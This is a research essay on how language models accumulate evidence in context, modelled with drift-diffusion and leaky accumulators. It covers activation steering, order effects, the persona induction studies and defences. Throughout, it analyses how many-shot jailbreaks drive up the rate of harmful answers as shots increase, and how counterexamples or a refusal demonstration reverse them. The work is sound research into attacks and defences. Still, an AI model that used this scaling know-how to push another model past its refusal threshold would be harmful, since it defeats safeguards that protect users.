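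Constant steering can also degrade a model's replies over a long conversation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a test that applied difference-of-means steering to Qwen3-8B for 20 turns. The share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended subject fell from 36% to 10%, largely because the model began to repeat itself. A one-word Yes or No answer is too short to show this kind of side effect.

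### A steered belief meets new evidence

A real shift in the starting point should persist as more evidence arrives. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with coin tosses instead of personality questions. The paper distinguishes a belief's content (what it predicts now) from its weight (how many new observations the prediction is worth).

Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If both began with no idea of the coin's bias, both now predict a 50% chance of heads. One more head raises the first person's prediction to 60% but the second's to only 51%. The two predictions had the same content, but the second moved less because it had a weight of 40 tosses rather than 2.

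To measure weight in a language model, Li and colleagues gave it a record of tosses, added new tosses and recorded its prediction. They repeated this with different shares of heads in the old and new tosses and fitted

prediction = constant + A × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

weight = number of new tosses × A / S

For an ideal observer, this gives exactly the number of old tosses. The results for the nine open models tested, which had from 8 to 397 billion parameters, were often far from that. A written record of 64 tosses was worth between 20 and 53 new ones, depending on the model and the question. A one-line summary of the same tosses was worth between 9 and 151.

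Li and colleagues subtracted the average activation for records with 25% heads from the average for records with 75% heads. They added this vector once, at the last 4 or 16 token positions of a record of 16 tosses. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, predictions differed between the two steering directions about as much as between real records with 75% and 25% heads, and sometimes more. The steering had therefore given the models the content of the belief, which is how often the coin lands heads.

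Next, they added either 16 new tosses or a neutral passage of the same length, which described a town library. The table gives the share of the original difference in predictions that remained:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered belief, after 16 new tosses | −5% to 12% | 7% to 24% | 34% to 61% |
| Belief from a real record, after 16 new tosses | 42% | 43% | 29% |
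| Steered belief, after the neutral passage | 156% to 166% | 100% to 107% | 59% to 60% |
| Belief from a real record, after the neutral passage | 90% | 87% | 80% |

In the two 8B models, sixteen tosses almost undid the steered belief, although the models responded to the new tosses no more strongly than usual. The library passage did not weaken the belief, so distance alone cannot explain why the tosses did. In Llama, the passage strengthened the belief. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra text drew attention away from the recorded tosses, which gave the steering relatively more influence.

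They explain the difference by proposing that these models estimate the answer afresh from the text each time they respond, rather than keeping a running count of evidence. On this account, a model can reread a real record, but there is no text to support a steered belief. In another test, they tried to steer the weight itself by adding the average difference between records of 64 and 8 tosses to a short record. In Llama, the short record was still worth only 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for the long one.

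A steered belief persisted in Qwen3.8-27B at least as well as one from a real record. Three quarters of the model's layers use a recurrent state, a summary that the network updates as it reads, which could carry the steered belief forward. But it was the only model with recurrent layers in the steering test, and it is also larger and newer than the other two.

### Does this contradict a shifted prior?

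A steered belief normally fades somewhat in a coin-tossing task. An observer estimating a rate averages old and new evidence, so any initial belief counts for less as tosses accumulate. The loss of the steered belief in this task is therefore not in itself evidence against a prior shift. In a choice between two characters, the prior log-odds and the evidence add up, so a head start of 1.5 doesn't shrink as more evidence arrives.

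The speed of the loss is more informative. Putting the longest-lasting steered result for each 8B model into Li and colleagues' formula gives a weight of about 4 tosses in Llama and 6 in Qwen3-8B, compared with about 12 and 10 for the real record of 16 tosses. These weights are calculated from their published figures. On this reading, steering created something like a weak prior.

The timing of the steering matters even more. Li and colleagues added the vector once, before the new tosses arrived, whereas Bigelow and colleagues applied it throughout the prompt. When Li and colleagues also applied their vector at every position, it shifted the log-odds in Llama 3.1 8B by a constant amount that new tosses did not remove. This agrees with what Bigelow and colleagues found in the same model on a very different task.

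The other two models did not show the constant offset that the formula assumes. In Qwen3.8-27B, the offset grew as more tosses arrived, which looks more like a drift bias. In Qwen3-8B, the vector had no effect on the initial prediction but shifted later predictions by 1.0 to 2.3 in log-odds once new tosses arrived. The model's response to the share of heads in those tosses also fell, from 0.67 to 0.10. Some of that fall is expected, because predictions near 0% or 100% have little room to move.

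The two studies can therefore both be right about Llama. Steering shifts the log-odds by a constant while it is on, but the shift does not last once new evidence arrives without it. This makes "starting point" a questionable name, because in a perfect accumulator a single shift at the start would stay in the total. Here the steering has to continue until the model answers, which is more like holding the bound at a different level. The answers in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish a moved start from a moved bound, but adding the vector once and then supplying more evidence can.

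Nobody appears to have steered a model only while it reads the opening of a many-shot prompt, before the first shot, and then measured the curve over N. A shift of the same size at every N would support the view that steering moves a true starting point. If the shift disappeared after a few shots, steering would be better described as a change in how the model answers.

Another useful test is whether the steered belief appears in other kinds of answer. In the coin task, Li and colleagues read the model's probability of heads as the next word and also asked it to estimate the number of heads in the next hundred tosses. A real belief about the coin should affect both answers, but in the 8B models one-time steering changed the first and hardly affected the second, which moved by at most half a percentage point in Llama.

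Even a prior stated in plain words does not always shift a model's log-odds by the right amount. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI and told them how common each kind was. By Bayes' rule, changing the stated odds from 1:4 to 4:1, for example, should add ln 16, or about 2.8, to the log-odds for every text. Base models, which have had no chat training, shifted by less than the stated change in odds, and most of the chat-trained versions shifted by more.

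### When beliefs lie on a curve

The derivation of a·m assumes that a belief changes along a straight line in the network's activations. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a case where a belief follows a curve. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution, so it had in effect learned the mean and the spread.

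Lists with means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, produced activations that formed a smooth curve, with neighbouring means next to each other. A simple classifier that could distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 did worse on pairs of higher means, which suggests that the direction for "a higher mean" changes along the curve.

Steering in a straight line goes wrong because the midpoint between two points on a curve generally lies off the curve. The difference-of-means vector runs from the average activation for a mean of 300 to the average for a mean of 700. Steering halfway along this vector should make the model predict numbers around 500 with the usual spread. When Sarfati and colleagues tried this, the mean reached 500 but the spread became much too large. Steering along the curve moved the mean and kept the spread close to 100.

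If the model's normal activations lie along a curve, that could explain why a·m works at small magnitudes but fails at large ones. A short piece of a curve is nearly straight, so a small step along the steering vector stays close to activations that the model normally produces. A large step moves far from them, and the later layers may then respond unpredictably. Normalisation and curvature could both contribute to the collapse that Bigelow and colleagues observed.

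The curve also suggests that a good fit to yes/no answers may miss other changes. In the number task, a researcher who recorded only the mean would have judged straight-line steering a success. A steered model might similarly give the expected Yes to a question about psychopathy while its uncertainty or its answers on other subjects also changed. However, Sarfati and colleagues studied only numerical tasks in models without chat training, and nobody has yet mapped the path between a polite character and an unwanted one in the same way.

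## Do models weigh every example equally?

In a simple accumulator, an example's weight does not depend on its position in the prompt, so shuffling the examples changes neither the total nor the answer. The same is true of the belief dynamics model, because its formula includes the number of shots but not their order. If a language model gave more weight to the first or latest examples, reordering them could move a prompt across the threshold.

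The most relevant evidence comes from three 2026 studies. In one, language models counted letters; in another, they looked for a biased button; and in the third, they solved mainly arithmetic problems after receiving a suggested answer. None of the studies used jailbreaks, so their results apply to many-shot prompts only by analogy.

### Counting letters

*Counting on Thinking* tested seven language models on a task that can be solved perfectly by keeping a running total. Each model saw one letter per turn of a conversation and had to identify at the end which of two target letters, such as A and B, had appeared more often. The standard version had 40 letters, 22 of one and 18 of the other. The experimenters filled in WAIT as the model's reply to every letter except the last, so the model always saw the whole sequence. It then answered either directly or after writing out its reasoning.

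To estimate each model's integration kernel, the weight of every position in the sequence, the researchers took 200 sequences and fitted

preference for A over B = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

The preference is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. Each x is +1 if the letter in that position is A and −1 if it is B, and each w is the weight of that position. A model that counts correctly has 40 equal weights, so its kernel is a flat line.

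The kernels for direct answers were far from flat, with a small peak at the first letter, low weights through most of the sequence and a steep rise at the end. In most conditions, the models gave the correct letter an average probability of 50% or less. Their answers were worse on longer sequences, even though the gap between the two counts grew from two letters in the shortest sequences to six in the longest.

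When the models reasoned before answering, their answers improved and they weighted the letters almost equally. In most of the reasoning that *Counting on Thinking* examined, the model went back through the letters and wrote down intermediate counts. This suggests that it counted the letters after reading them all, not as it read. But the researchers did not check whether the network already held a running count that it failed to use when answering directly.

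When the models answered directly, they became more confident and less accurate over ten games in one conversation, despite feedback after each game. They also gave more weight to the last letter as the games went on.

A kernel that rises towards the end could come from leak, the loss of part of the total at each step, or, without any leak, from each new letter receiving more weight on arrival than the one before. The kernel cannot separate these explanations because it measures only the weight a letter receives on arrival multiplied by the share of it that survives to the end. Leak alone does not explain the small peak at the first letter, because it would give that letter the least weight.

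It is unclear how far these results carry over to many-shot prompts, because models were told to count the letters but are not told to count the insulting replies in a prompt. A model that is bad at deliberate counting could still weigh its examples equally. The format may also matter, since the letters arrived in separate turns. The models were fairly small too, and the largest of the seven used only 12 billion parameters per token. Still, the results are a reason to expect order to matter more when a model answers directly than when it reasons first.

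### Forgetful and stubborn players

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models in a game with four buttons. One button showed red 90% of the time and green 10%, while the other three showed each colour half the time. A player pressed one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds and then had to name the biased button.

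Each result is a piece of evidence about the button pressed. Red is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if that button is the biased one, which adds 0.59 to its log-odds. Green is only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely, which subtracts 1.61. A perfect player adds up all the results with equal weight. To describe imperfect players, the researchers fitted a memory parameter, β:

- β > 0 (forgetful): weight = exp(−β × rounds since the result)
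- β = 0 (perfect): weight = 1
- β < 0 (stubborn): weight = exp(β × rounds before the result)

A forgetful player relies on the latest results and a stubborn one on the earliest. The table gives some of the fitted values. The last column, calculated from β, is the share of its weight that a result keeps for each round it is away from the final round, for a forgetful player, or the first round, for a stubborn one.

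| Player | β | Favoured results | Weight kept per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.081 | Latest | 92% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | −0.037 | Earliest | 96% |
| GPT-5, high effort | −0.005 | Nearly even | 99.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | −2.337 | Earliest | 10% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | −0.047 | Earliest | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | 0.255 | Latest | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high effort | −0.056 | Earliest | 95% |
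| Qwen3 235B, one-word answers | 0.649 | Latest | 52% |

Reasoning again made the weights more even. With high effort, all eight models tested in both modes had values between −0.056 and 0.013. In one game played by gpt-oss-20b, for example, button C had the better record early on, but by the end the evidence slightly favoured A, which had shown red three times out of four, against five out of seven for C. With low effort, the model noted that C had been red twice and chose C. With high effort, it listed all fifteen results, worked out each button's share of reds and correctly chose A.

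In the letter task, all the direct answers favoured later evidence on average, but in the button game some models favoured later evidence and others favoured earlier evidence. Part of the difference may come from the method. A single β can only make the weights rise or fall steadily, so it cannot represent a kernel that is high at both ends. Guiomar and colleagues also warn that β is hard to estimate for players who choose almost at random, because evidence of any age hardly affects their choices. The players also chose which buttons to press, whereas the experimenter chooses every example in a many-shot prompt.

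Fifteen rounds are also too few to measure a slow leak. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b look much alike in the button game, but if their high-effort values applied to a prompt with 128 examples, the last example would have about half the weight of the first for GPT-5 and only 0.3% of it for gpt-oss-20b.

### When a suggestion meets an existing answer

A perfect accumulator also starts from the prior log-odds and keeps their weight at 1, however much evidence follows. Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured that weight in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*.

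They first recorded how probable a language model found various answers to a problem. Then they gave it the same problem with a suggested answer, which came either from a user or from a software tool such as a calculator. For example, the model might have to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, after a calculator reported 137. They compared the log-odds of the suggested answer against the correct one before and after the suggestion:

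log-odds after = w × log-odds before + effect of the suggestion

On arithmetic, the weight w on a model's initial log-odds was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested. With a weight of 0.4, a model that initially gives the wrong answer log-odds of −4 behaves as if it had started at −1.6. The weight also depended on the source, ranging from 0.30 to 0.85 for suggestions from a user and from 0 to 0.44 for those from a tool. So the models relied less on their initial log-odds when a tool contradicted them than when a user did, in addition to any extra trust they placed in the tool's answer.

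If each new message acts on the log-odds that the previous one left behind, two messages give

log-odds after both = w² × log-odds before + w × first effect + second effect

This is a leaky accumulator that, at each step, keeps a share w of its total, including the starting point. It predicts that two agreeing messages will have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and that the later of two messages will have more effect.

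Kawada and Kellis tested both predictions on 300 problems per model. The combined effect fell short of the sum by 39% to 71% of the first message's effect, depending on the model. The weights from the single-message experiment predicted a shortfall of 47% to 91%. The later message had more influence, but the difference was smaller than the formula implies. When the second message was an exact copy of the first, it had little effect, which does not fit the formula because the formula treats a copy like any other message.

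Discounting copies is sensible because a repeated message contains no new information. It could also help explain why later shots add less in the belief dynamics model. Kowalyshyn and colleagues attribute this to later examples partly repeating earlier ones. If models discount exact copies, they may also partly discount close paraphrases, but this is a guess until someone varies how similar the examples in a prompt are.

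The same weights cannot apply to shots. An accumulator that kept 65% of its total at each shot would almost stop growing after ten shots, since the eleventh would add only about 1% as much as the first. But Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers more often at 205 shots than at 128 in every category that Anil and colleagues reported. A suggested answer addresses the question the model has to solve, while a shot answers a different one, which may explain why a suggestion displaces much more of what came before.

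### What leak does to a threshold

Even a slow leak can shift a threshold substantially. The following calculation is derived from the textbook leaky accumulator and is not an experimental result.

Suppose each shot adds v, and the total keeps a share r of its value from one shot to the next. After N shots the total is

v + vr + vr² + … + vr^(N−1) = v × (1 − r^N) / (1 − r)

The latest shot contributes v, the one before it contributes rv, and so on. As N grows, r^N shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches a ceiling of v/(1 − r).

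In the earlier drift-diffusion example, each shot added 0.5, so the total rose by the required 8 after 16 shots. If the model keeps only 95% of the total at each step, the ceiling is 0.5/0.05 = 10, and the total passes 8 at the 32nd shot. If it keeps 93%, the ceiling is 0.5/0.07 = 7.1, and the total never reaches 8. The total can reach 8 only if the model keeps more than 93.75% per step, because at 93.75% the ceiling is exactly 8.

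The table compares these totals with those from a power-law discount of the kind Bigelow and colleagues use. With that discount, the total evidence after N shots is 2√N, which also reaches 8 at 16 shots.

| Shots | No leak | 95% kept | 93% kept | Power law, 2√N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 11.3 |
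| 64 | 32.0 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 16.0 |
| 128 | 64.0 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 22.6 |

Both leak and the power law make later shots raise the total by less. The power law only slows the growth, so a finite number of shots is always enough to reach the threshold, but with leak the total may level off below it. If the totals are log-odds, the probability of the behaviour levels off at 88% when the accumulator keeps 95% of its total at each step, and at 30% when it keeps 93%.

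For a developer, this is the most important difference between the two formulas, but it is hard to see in short prompts. Up to eight shots, the two leaky totals differ by at most 0.3, even though only one of them has a threshold.

The published curves rule out a fast leak in at least one case. An accumulator that keeps 95% of its total at each step has completed 96% of its rise by 64 shots, but Claude 2.0's rate of harmful answers about deception rose from 37% at 64 shots to 73% at 205. Growth that late requires the accumulator to keep a share much closer to 100%. At 99%, for example, about half of the rise would still be to come after 64 shots. The harmful-answer rates are averages over many questions, but the argument still holds because the average levels off once every question's total has.

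The calculation so far assumes that the evidence leaks but the model's reluctance does not. If the reluctance is part of the total, which then starts at −8 and leaks towards 0, leak has the opposite effect. The total passes 0 after 12 shots when it keeps 95% of its value per step and after 11 when it keeps 93%, because the reluctance fades while new evidence keeps arriving. A high bound and a low starting point are therefore interchangeable only in a perfect accumulator, which has no leak.

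There are reasons to favour either version for a language model. Training stores the reluctance in the weights, which affect every answer, so there is no obvious reason for it to fade. But Kawada and Kellis found discounted priors, which suggests that it may fade. So does a result from Li and colleagues, who steered a model's belief once and found that it counted for only as much as a few coin tosses when new tosses arrived.

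### Different weights, same curve

A curve of behaviour against N cannot show how a model weighs its examples by position. In most many-shot experiments every example shows the same behaviour, so the total depends only on the sum of the weights. A forgetful accumulator gives the latest example a weight of 1, the one before it r, the one before that r², and so on. A stubborn one gives the first example a weight of 1, the second r, the third r², and so on. The sums are equal at every N, so the two curves are identical, and both models have a threshold of 32 shots in the example with 95% kept.

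The power-law discount allows even more readings. The term γN^(1−α) could mean that the first example has the most weight and each later one adds less. It could also mean that all examples in a prompt count equally, but each counts for less in a longer prompt. Bigelow and colleagues derive the term by shrinking the whole sum, which suggests equal weights, but their data are consistent with any weights that sum to this term. Averaging over random sequences also hides most effects of order.

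### Rules that imitate accumulation

Some rules produce the same curves without adding up any evidence. Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues simulated two of them on the moving-dots task (*Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, 2020).

In extrema detection, the viewer waits for one moment of very strong motion and answers based on that moment alone. In the snapshot rule, the viewer samples the motion once, at a random time. The viewer guesses if no extreme moment occurs, or if the snapshot would have come too late.

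When the experimenter fixed the viewing time, the snapshot and extrema-detection rules both produced S-shaped curves of choice against motion strength, as accumulation did. They also produced nearly flat kernels, which make every moment seem to influence the choice about equally. A snapshot uses only one moment per trial, but that moment is equally likely to be any of them, so the influence evens out over thousands of trials. Extrema detection favours early moments slightly, but the slope is too small to see if extreme moments are rare.

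Nobody knows how clearly the viewer sees each moment of motion, so rules that waste most of the evidence can still match an accumulator's accuracy if each moment is clear enough. In fits to real viewers, extrema detection needed a signal four to seven times as strong as accumulation did. Accuracy also rose with viewing time under both rules, but only because longer viewing left fewer trials on which the viewer had to guess.

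To tell the strategies apart, Stine and colleagues had six people do the task in two ways, sometimes answering when ready and sometimes when the display stopped. The clarity of the motion should be the same in both, so they estimated it from the first kind of trial and used that estimate to predict the second. They separately measured how long each person took to see and respond. Under these constraints, extrema detection failed for all six. Accumulation without leak described three well, two others showed a leak with a time constant of just over 0.8 seconds, and no model fit the sixth.

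*Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* later found that data from monkeys, humans and rats favoured accumulation. It points out that extrema detection always gives early evidence more weight, so it cannot explain the kernels of people who relied more on late evidence.

The same problem arises for many-shot prompts. Imagine that a single example is enough to change the model's behaviour if it happens to be the right one, perhaps because it closely resembles the final question. The other examples do nothing. If each example has a chance h of being such a trigger, then

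P(N) = 1 − (1 − h)^N

The probability rises with N because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a trigger, and the curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic axis. The table compares this rule with Anil and colleagues' published percentages for Claude 2.0. The rule matches the measurements at 64 shots when h is 0.71% for deception and 0.23% for violence. This comparison is a rough check, not a published fit.

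| Shots | Deception, measured | Deception, trigger rule | Violence, measured | Violence, trigger rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2% | 5.6% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 5.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| 32 | 18.4% | 20.4% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| 64 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| 128 | 51.2% | 59.9% | 28.9% | 25.5% |
| 205 | 72.7% | 76.9% | 39.1% | 37.6% |

The rule has one parameter and no accumulation, yet it comes fairly close from 32 shots upwards. In shorter prompts, it predicts several times too many harmful answers. The curve is flat at the start, and this part favours accumulation because it suggests that one example is rarely enough and that several have to work together. But grading mistakes matter most there, and a rule that needed two triggers would also produce a flat start.

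### A shuffling test

A direct test would keep the examples the same and change only their order. It could use the yes/no personality questions from Bigelow and colleagues about harmless traits, such as an interest in science, so it wouldn't require harmful material. Examples differ in how clearly they express a trait, and a researcher could measure the strength of each one beforehand by using it alone in a prompt.

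Suppose a prompt has 16 clear examples, each worth 0.75, and 16 faint ones, each worth 0.25. A perfect accumulator reaches a total of 16 in any order. One that keeps 95% of its running total at each step reaches 9.6 if the clear examples come last but 6.5 if they come first. If the totals are in log-odds and the bound is 8, the probability of the behaviour is 84% with the clear examples last and 18% with them first. An accumulator that gives earlier examples more weight would show the opposite pattern.

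In practice, the researcher would shuffle each set of examples many times, record the log-odds of the answer for every order and estimate a kernel by regression, as in the letter task. Repeating this at several prompt lengths would separate explanations that a curve in N cannot:

| Rule | Kernel | Weight of the first example in longer prompts | Weight of the last example in longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
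| Perfect accumulation | Flat | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Forgetful | Rises towards the end | Falls | Unchanged |
| Stubborn | Falls towards the end | Unchanged | Falls |
| Equal weights with a power-law discount | Flat | Falls | Falls |

The shuffles would also show how much order matters in total. If the log-odds vary little between orders of the same set but a lot between different sets, the choice of examples matters more than their order, and a formula in N loses little by ignoring order. If order matters a lot, it adds to the noise that makes averaged curves shallower. Running the test with and without reasoning would show whether reasoning evens out the weights here, as it did in the letter and button tasks.

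Shuffling alone would not expose the trigger rule, because a trigger could work equally well anywhere in the prompt. The researcher would also need to remove one example at a time. In an accumulator, each removal lowers the log-odds a little, roughly in line with that example's strength and position. Under the trigger rule, most removals change nothing, but removing the trigger undoes the whole effect. This experiment is easy to run on a language model, whereas Stine and colleagues had to infer their viewers' strategies indirectly because they could not erase a person's memory of a trial before showing it again with one moment removed.

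## Can a model be brought back after it crosses the threshold?

The order of examples matters most when a prompt contains evidence for both behaviours. Suppose a prompt has enough examples of an unwanted behaviour to take a language model past its threshold, N\*, followed by counterexamples in which the assistant behaves properly. If the bound is absorbing, the counterexamples change nothing. If the log-odds are a running total, the counterexamples bring the model back gradually. If the latest examples count most, a few counterexamples should be enough to bring it back.

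### What each model predicts

The numbers in this table come from formulas, not measurements. As in the earlier example, the log-odds are −6 with no shots, and every model crosses its threshold at 16 shots. The prompt contains 64 shots, followed by counterexamples that are each as strong as a shot.

| Model | Counterexamples needed to return to even odds |
|---|---|
| Absorbing bound | No number is enough |
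| Power law, steps shrink along the whole prompt | 80 |
| Equal steps, no leak | 48 |
| Power law, equal weights that shrink with total length | 26 |
| Power law, separate count for each behaviour | 16 |
| 95% of the evidence kept per step | 5 |

The belief dynamics model appears three times because its formula covers only prompts in which every example favours the same behaviour. If each example's effect shrinks with its position in the whole prompt, the first counterexample counts as the 65th example and subtracts only 0.09 from the log-odds. If the examples of each behaviour are counted separately, the first counterexample subtracts 1.5. The separate evidence terms that Kowalyshyn and colleagues fitted to mixed prompts support the second version, though their task used grids and rings of nouns.

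### Harmless facts and a new persona

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, filled prompts with questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, written in the first person. Each fact, such as his birthplace, was harmless on its own. They then asked the model for its name and other personal details, and collected 100 answers for each number of facts in the prompt.

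Llama 3.3 70B's answers followed an S-curve that Bigelow and colleagues' formula fitted well. About half the answers matched Hitler with six facts, and nearly all did with 15. The model's answers to unrelated questions became more harmful at the same time. GPT-4.1 behaved similarly but levelled off at about 90%, which the formula can describe only with an added ceiling. Three other data sets, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, had almost no effect even with 90 examples, so their drift in an accumulator model is close to zero. Berczi and colleagues suggest that this is because these lists do not point to one well-known character.

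In another test, half the examples were facts about Hitler and half were ordinary assistant answers, with a formatting mark on one half. When the persona facts had the mark, a final question with the mark brought out the persona, while one without it got answers closer to the usual assistant's. Moving the mark to the assistant answers reversed the result. This is hard to reconcile with a single running total, or with a single absorbing bound that the model reaches while reading the examples, because the examples were the same whether or not the final question had the mark. The model seems to keep something like a separate total for each format.

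In the main reversal test, Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then gave it prompts with counterexamples, such as an assistant explaining that it has no body and so doesn't wear glasses. After two epochs (passes through the training data), the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the counterexamples recovered 68% of the alignment it had lost, as scored from its answers to unrelated questions. After five epochs, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the counterexamples recovered only 14%.

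Berczi and colleagues conclude that the persona "crystallises" in later epochs, but a running total would produce much the same drop in recovery. They propose that the log-odds of a persona are the sum of the model's original prior, a shift from fine-tuning and a shift from the prompt. Suppose that identity falls by the same proportion as alignment recovers. At epoch 2, a 68% recovery then takes identity from 71% to 23%, a fall of 2.1 in log-odds. At epoch 5, the same fall in log-odds takes identity from 99% to only 92%, a recovery of 7%. The measured recovery of 14% is therefore no sign that the counterexamples had become less effective. The calculation is rough, because a rate so close to 100% gives only a loose estimate of the log-odds.

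At epochs 1 and 2, the first four to eight counterexamples made the persona more likely, although their content pointed the other way. This does not fit a running total of evidence. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format triggered the persona at first because it resembled the training data, and the content took effect only later. Format also mattered in a model they had trained to show the persona only when a mark was present. Counterexamples with the mark cut the persona from 60% to 0%, while with unmarked ones it rose to 72%, although that rise could be chance if each figure is based on 100 answers.

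These experiments show that a prompt can partly undo a persona that came from training, but not what happens when examples in a prompt cause the persona and later examples oppose it. For that case, Berczi and colleagues report only that counterexamples slow the transition, which almost any accumulator would predict. The full paper they promised appears to be a study by Kim, Berczi and Ududec, which extends the work to nine personas and thirteen models. Its abstract reports that identity crosses 50% within 3 to 10 facts, but gives no result on reversal.

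### How much of this is role-play?

A model that answers as Hitler may simply have inferred that the prompt calls for an impression of him. Berczi and colleagues acknowledge that in some of their tests the model was aware of imitating a character. *Personascope* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, measures how firmly models hold a persona, partly by asking the model to step out of any character it may have been playing and say who it is.

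The follow-up calls personas that come from examples alone "surface role-play". The models readily gave the character's name but dropped the character when asked. After 32 examples, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Lord Voldemort but refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. It did give advice when the persona came from fine-tuning or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Claude Haiku 4.5 barely took on the personas. Most of these results rest on only eight samples per question.

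One sentence can undo the effect of 32 examples, which is strong evidence against an absorbing bound. It also complicates the idea of a running total. If the examples work as an unstated instruction to play a part, a plain instruction to stop can cancel them however many there are. An accumulator can represent that sentence as a piece of evidence with a very large weight, but it can't predict that weight.

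### One refusal at the end of the prompt

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports the closest experiment on real many-shot jailbreaks. The experiment added one fixed safety demonstration, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the final question. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

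| Model | No defence | One safety demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The paper labels these as results for 32 shots, but elsewhere it gives Qwen's undefended rate as 22.0% at 32 shots, rising to 39.5% in longer prompts. It also says Llama reached 63.5% at 64 shots. The reductions at 32 shots are therefore probably smaller than the table implies, though still large. The defended rates stayed about as low in prompts of up to 256 shots.

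If the threshold were an absorbing bound, which a model cannot leave once it crosses, the harmful answers would have continued. But a perfect accumulator does not fit well either, unless one refusal counts for far more than one harmful example. The effect of the refusal demonstration depended heavily on its position in the prompt. Llama gave harmful answers 58.0% of the time with the demonstration at the start and 42.5% with it in the middle. Assuming an undefended rate of 63.5%, the demonstration lowered the log-odds of a harmful answer by 0.2 at the start, 0.9 in the middle and 3.7 at the end.

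Those reductions grow about fourfold with each half of the prompt, as they would if the model lost about 8% of its total at every shot. This estimate uses only three published rates, and the end position, besides being later, differs from the others because it comes after the question. Harmful answers from Claude 2.0 also kept increasing far past the point in the prompt where such a fast leak would have stopped the increase.

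When the demonstration comes last, the prompt ends with a refusal of a different request, and the model might respond to that request instead of the user's. If it continued the refusal, its output would count as a safe answer to the original question. The tests on harmless questions make this less likely. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1 to 77.8 when the demonstration followed the question, so the model could still answer what the user had asked. The demonstration also barely raised its refusal rate on a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, from 9.0% to 9.2%.

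### Implicit fine-tuning

The same paper's alternative to the accumulator model is that harmful examples shift the activations much as a little fine-tuning would. On this account, the safety demonstration acts like a small training step in the opposite direction.

Training usually works by gradient descent. For each example, the software calculates the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The weights do not change when a model reads a prompt, but earlier mathematical work has found that attention to the examples in the prompt can have a similar effect on the output.

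The researchers looked for this movement in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They reduced the activations at the last token of a harmful question to two dimensions, chosen to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. With one example in the prompt, the question lay among the harmful requests. It moved steadily away with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and with 16 it lay among the harmless ones. An accumulator model would also predict steady movement.

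The equation for this movement does not explain it. In simplified form it is

change in activations ≈ −η × (average, over the N examples, of each example's effect)

where η is the size of the step. If the examples are about equally strong, the average is roughly the same for 2 examples as for 200. A larger N makes the average less noisy but does not move the activations further. To get growth with N, the effects have to be added up, as in the paper's equation for ordinary fine-tuning, or η has to grow with N. The paper gives no reason for η to do so.

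The paper's explanation of the defence, that the demonstration moves the question's own activations back towards refusal, has a more basic problem. In a causal transformer, the usual design for a language model, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a demonstration placed after the question cannot change the question's activations. It can only affect later tokens, including the point where the reply begins, which draws on both the question and the demonstration. The demonstration also did much less at the start or in the middle of the prompt, where it could change the question's activations, and this counts further against the explanation.

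A version of the account that adds up its steps would predict that a few refusals could outweigh many harmful examples, even without any leak. Suppose that training adjusts only the log-odds of the behaviour, and let p be its current probability. Under the usual training rule, each shot adds η(1 − p) to the log-odds and each counterexample subtracts ηp. As the behaviour becomes likely, further shots add very little, while each counterexample subtracts almost the full η. With the threshold again at 16 shots, this rule needs about nine counterexamples to undo 64 shots, whereas a perfect accumulator with equal steps needs 48. This prediction is derived here and is not a result from the paper.

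### Is the bound a point of commitment?

In longer conversations, too, a model's behaviour tends to persist but can still reverse. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, gave three open models series of similar questions and recorded whether each reply was a refusal. On one set of harmful requests, a refusal followed a refusal 90% of the time, and a non-refusal followed a non-refusal 67% of the time. After a non-refusal, the models therefore went back to refusing on the next question about a third of the time, which would not happen if answering were an absorbing state.

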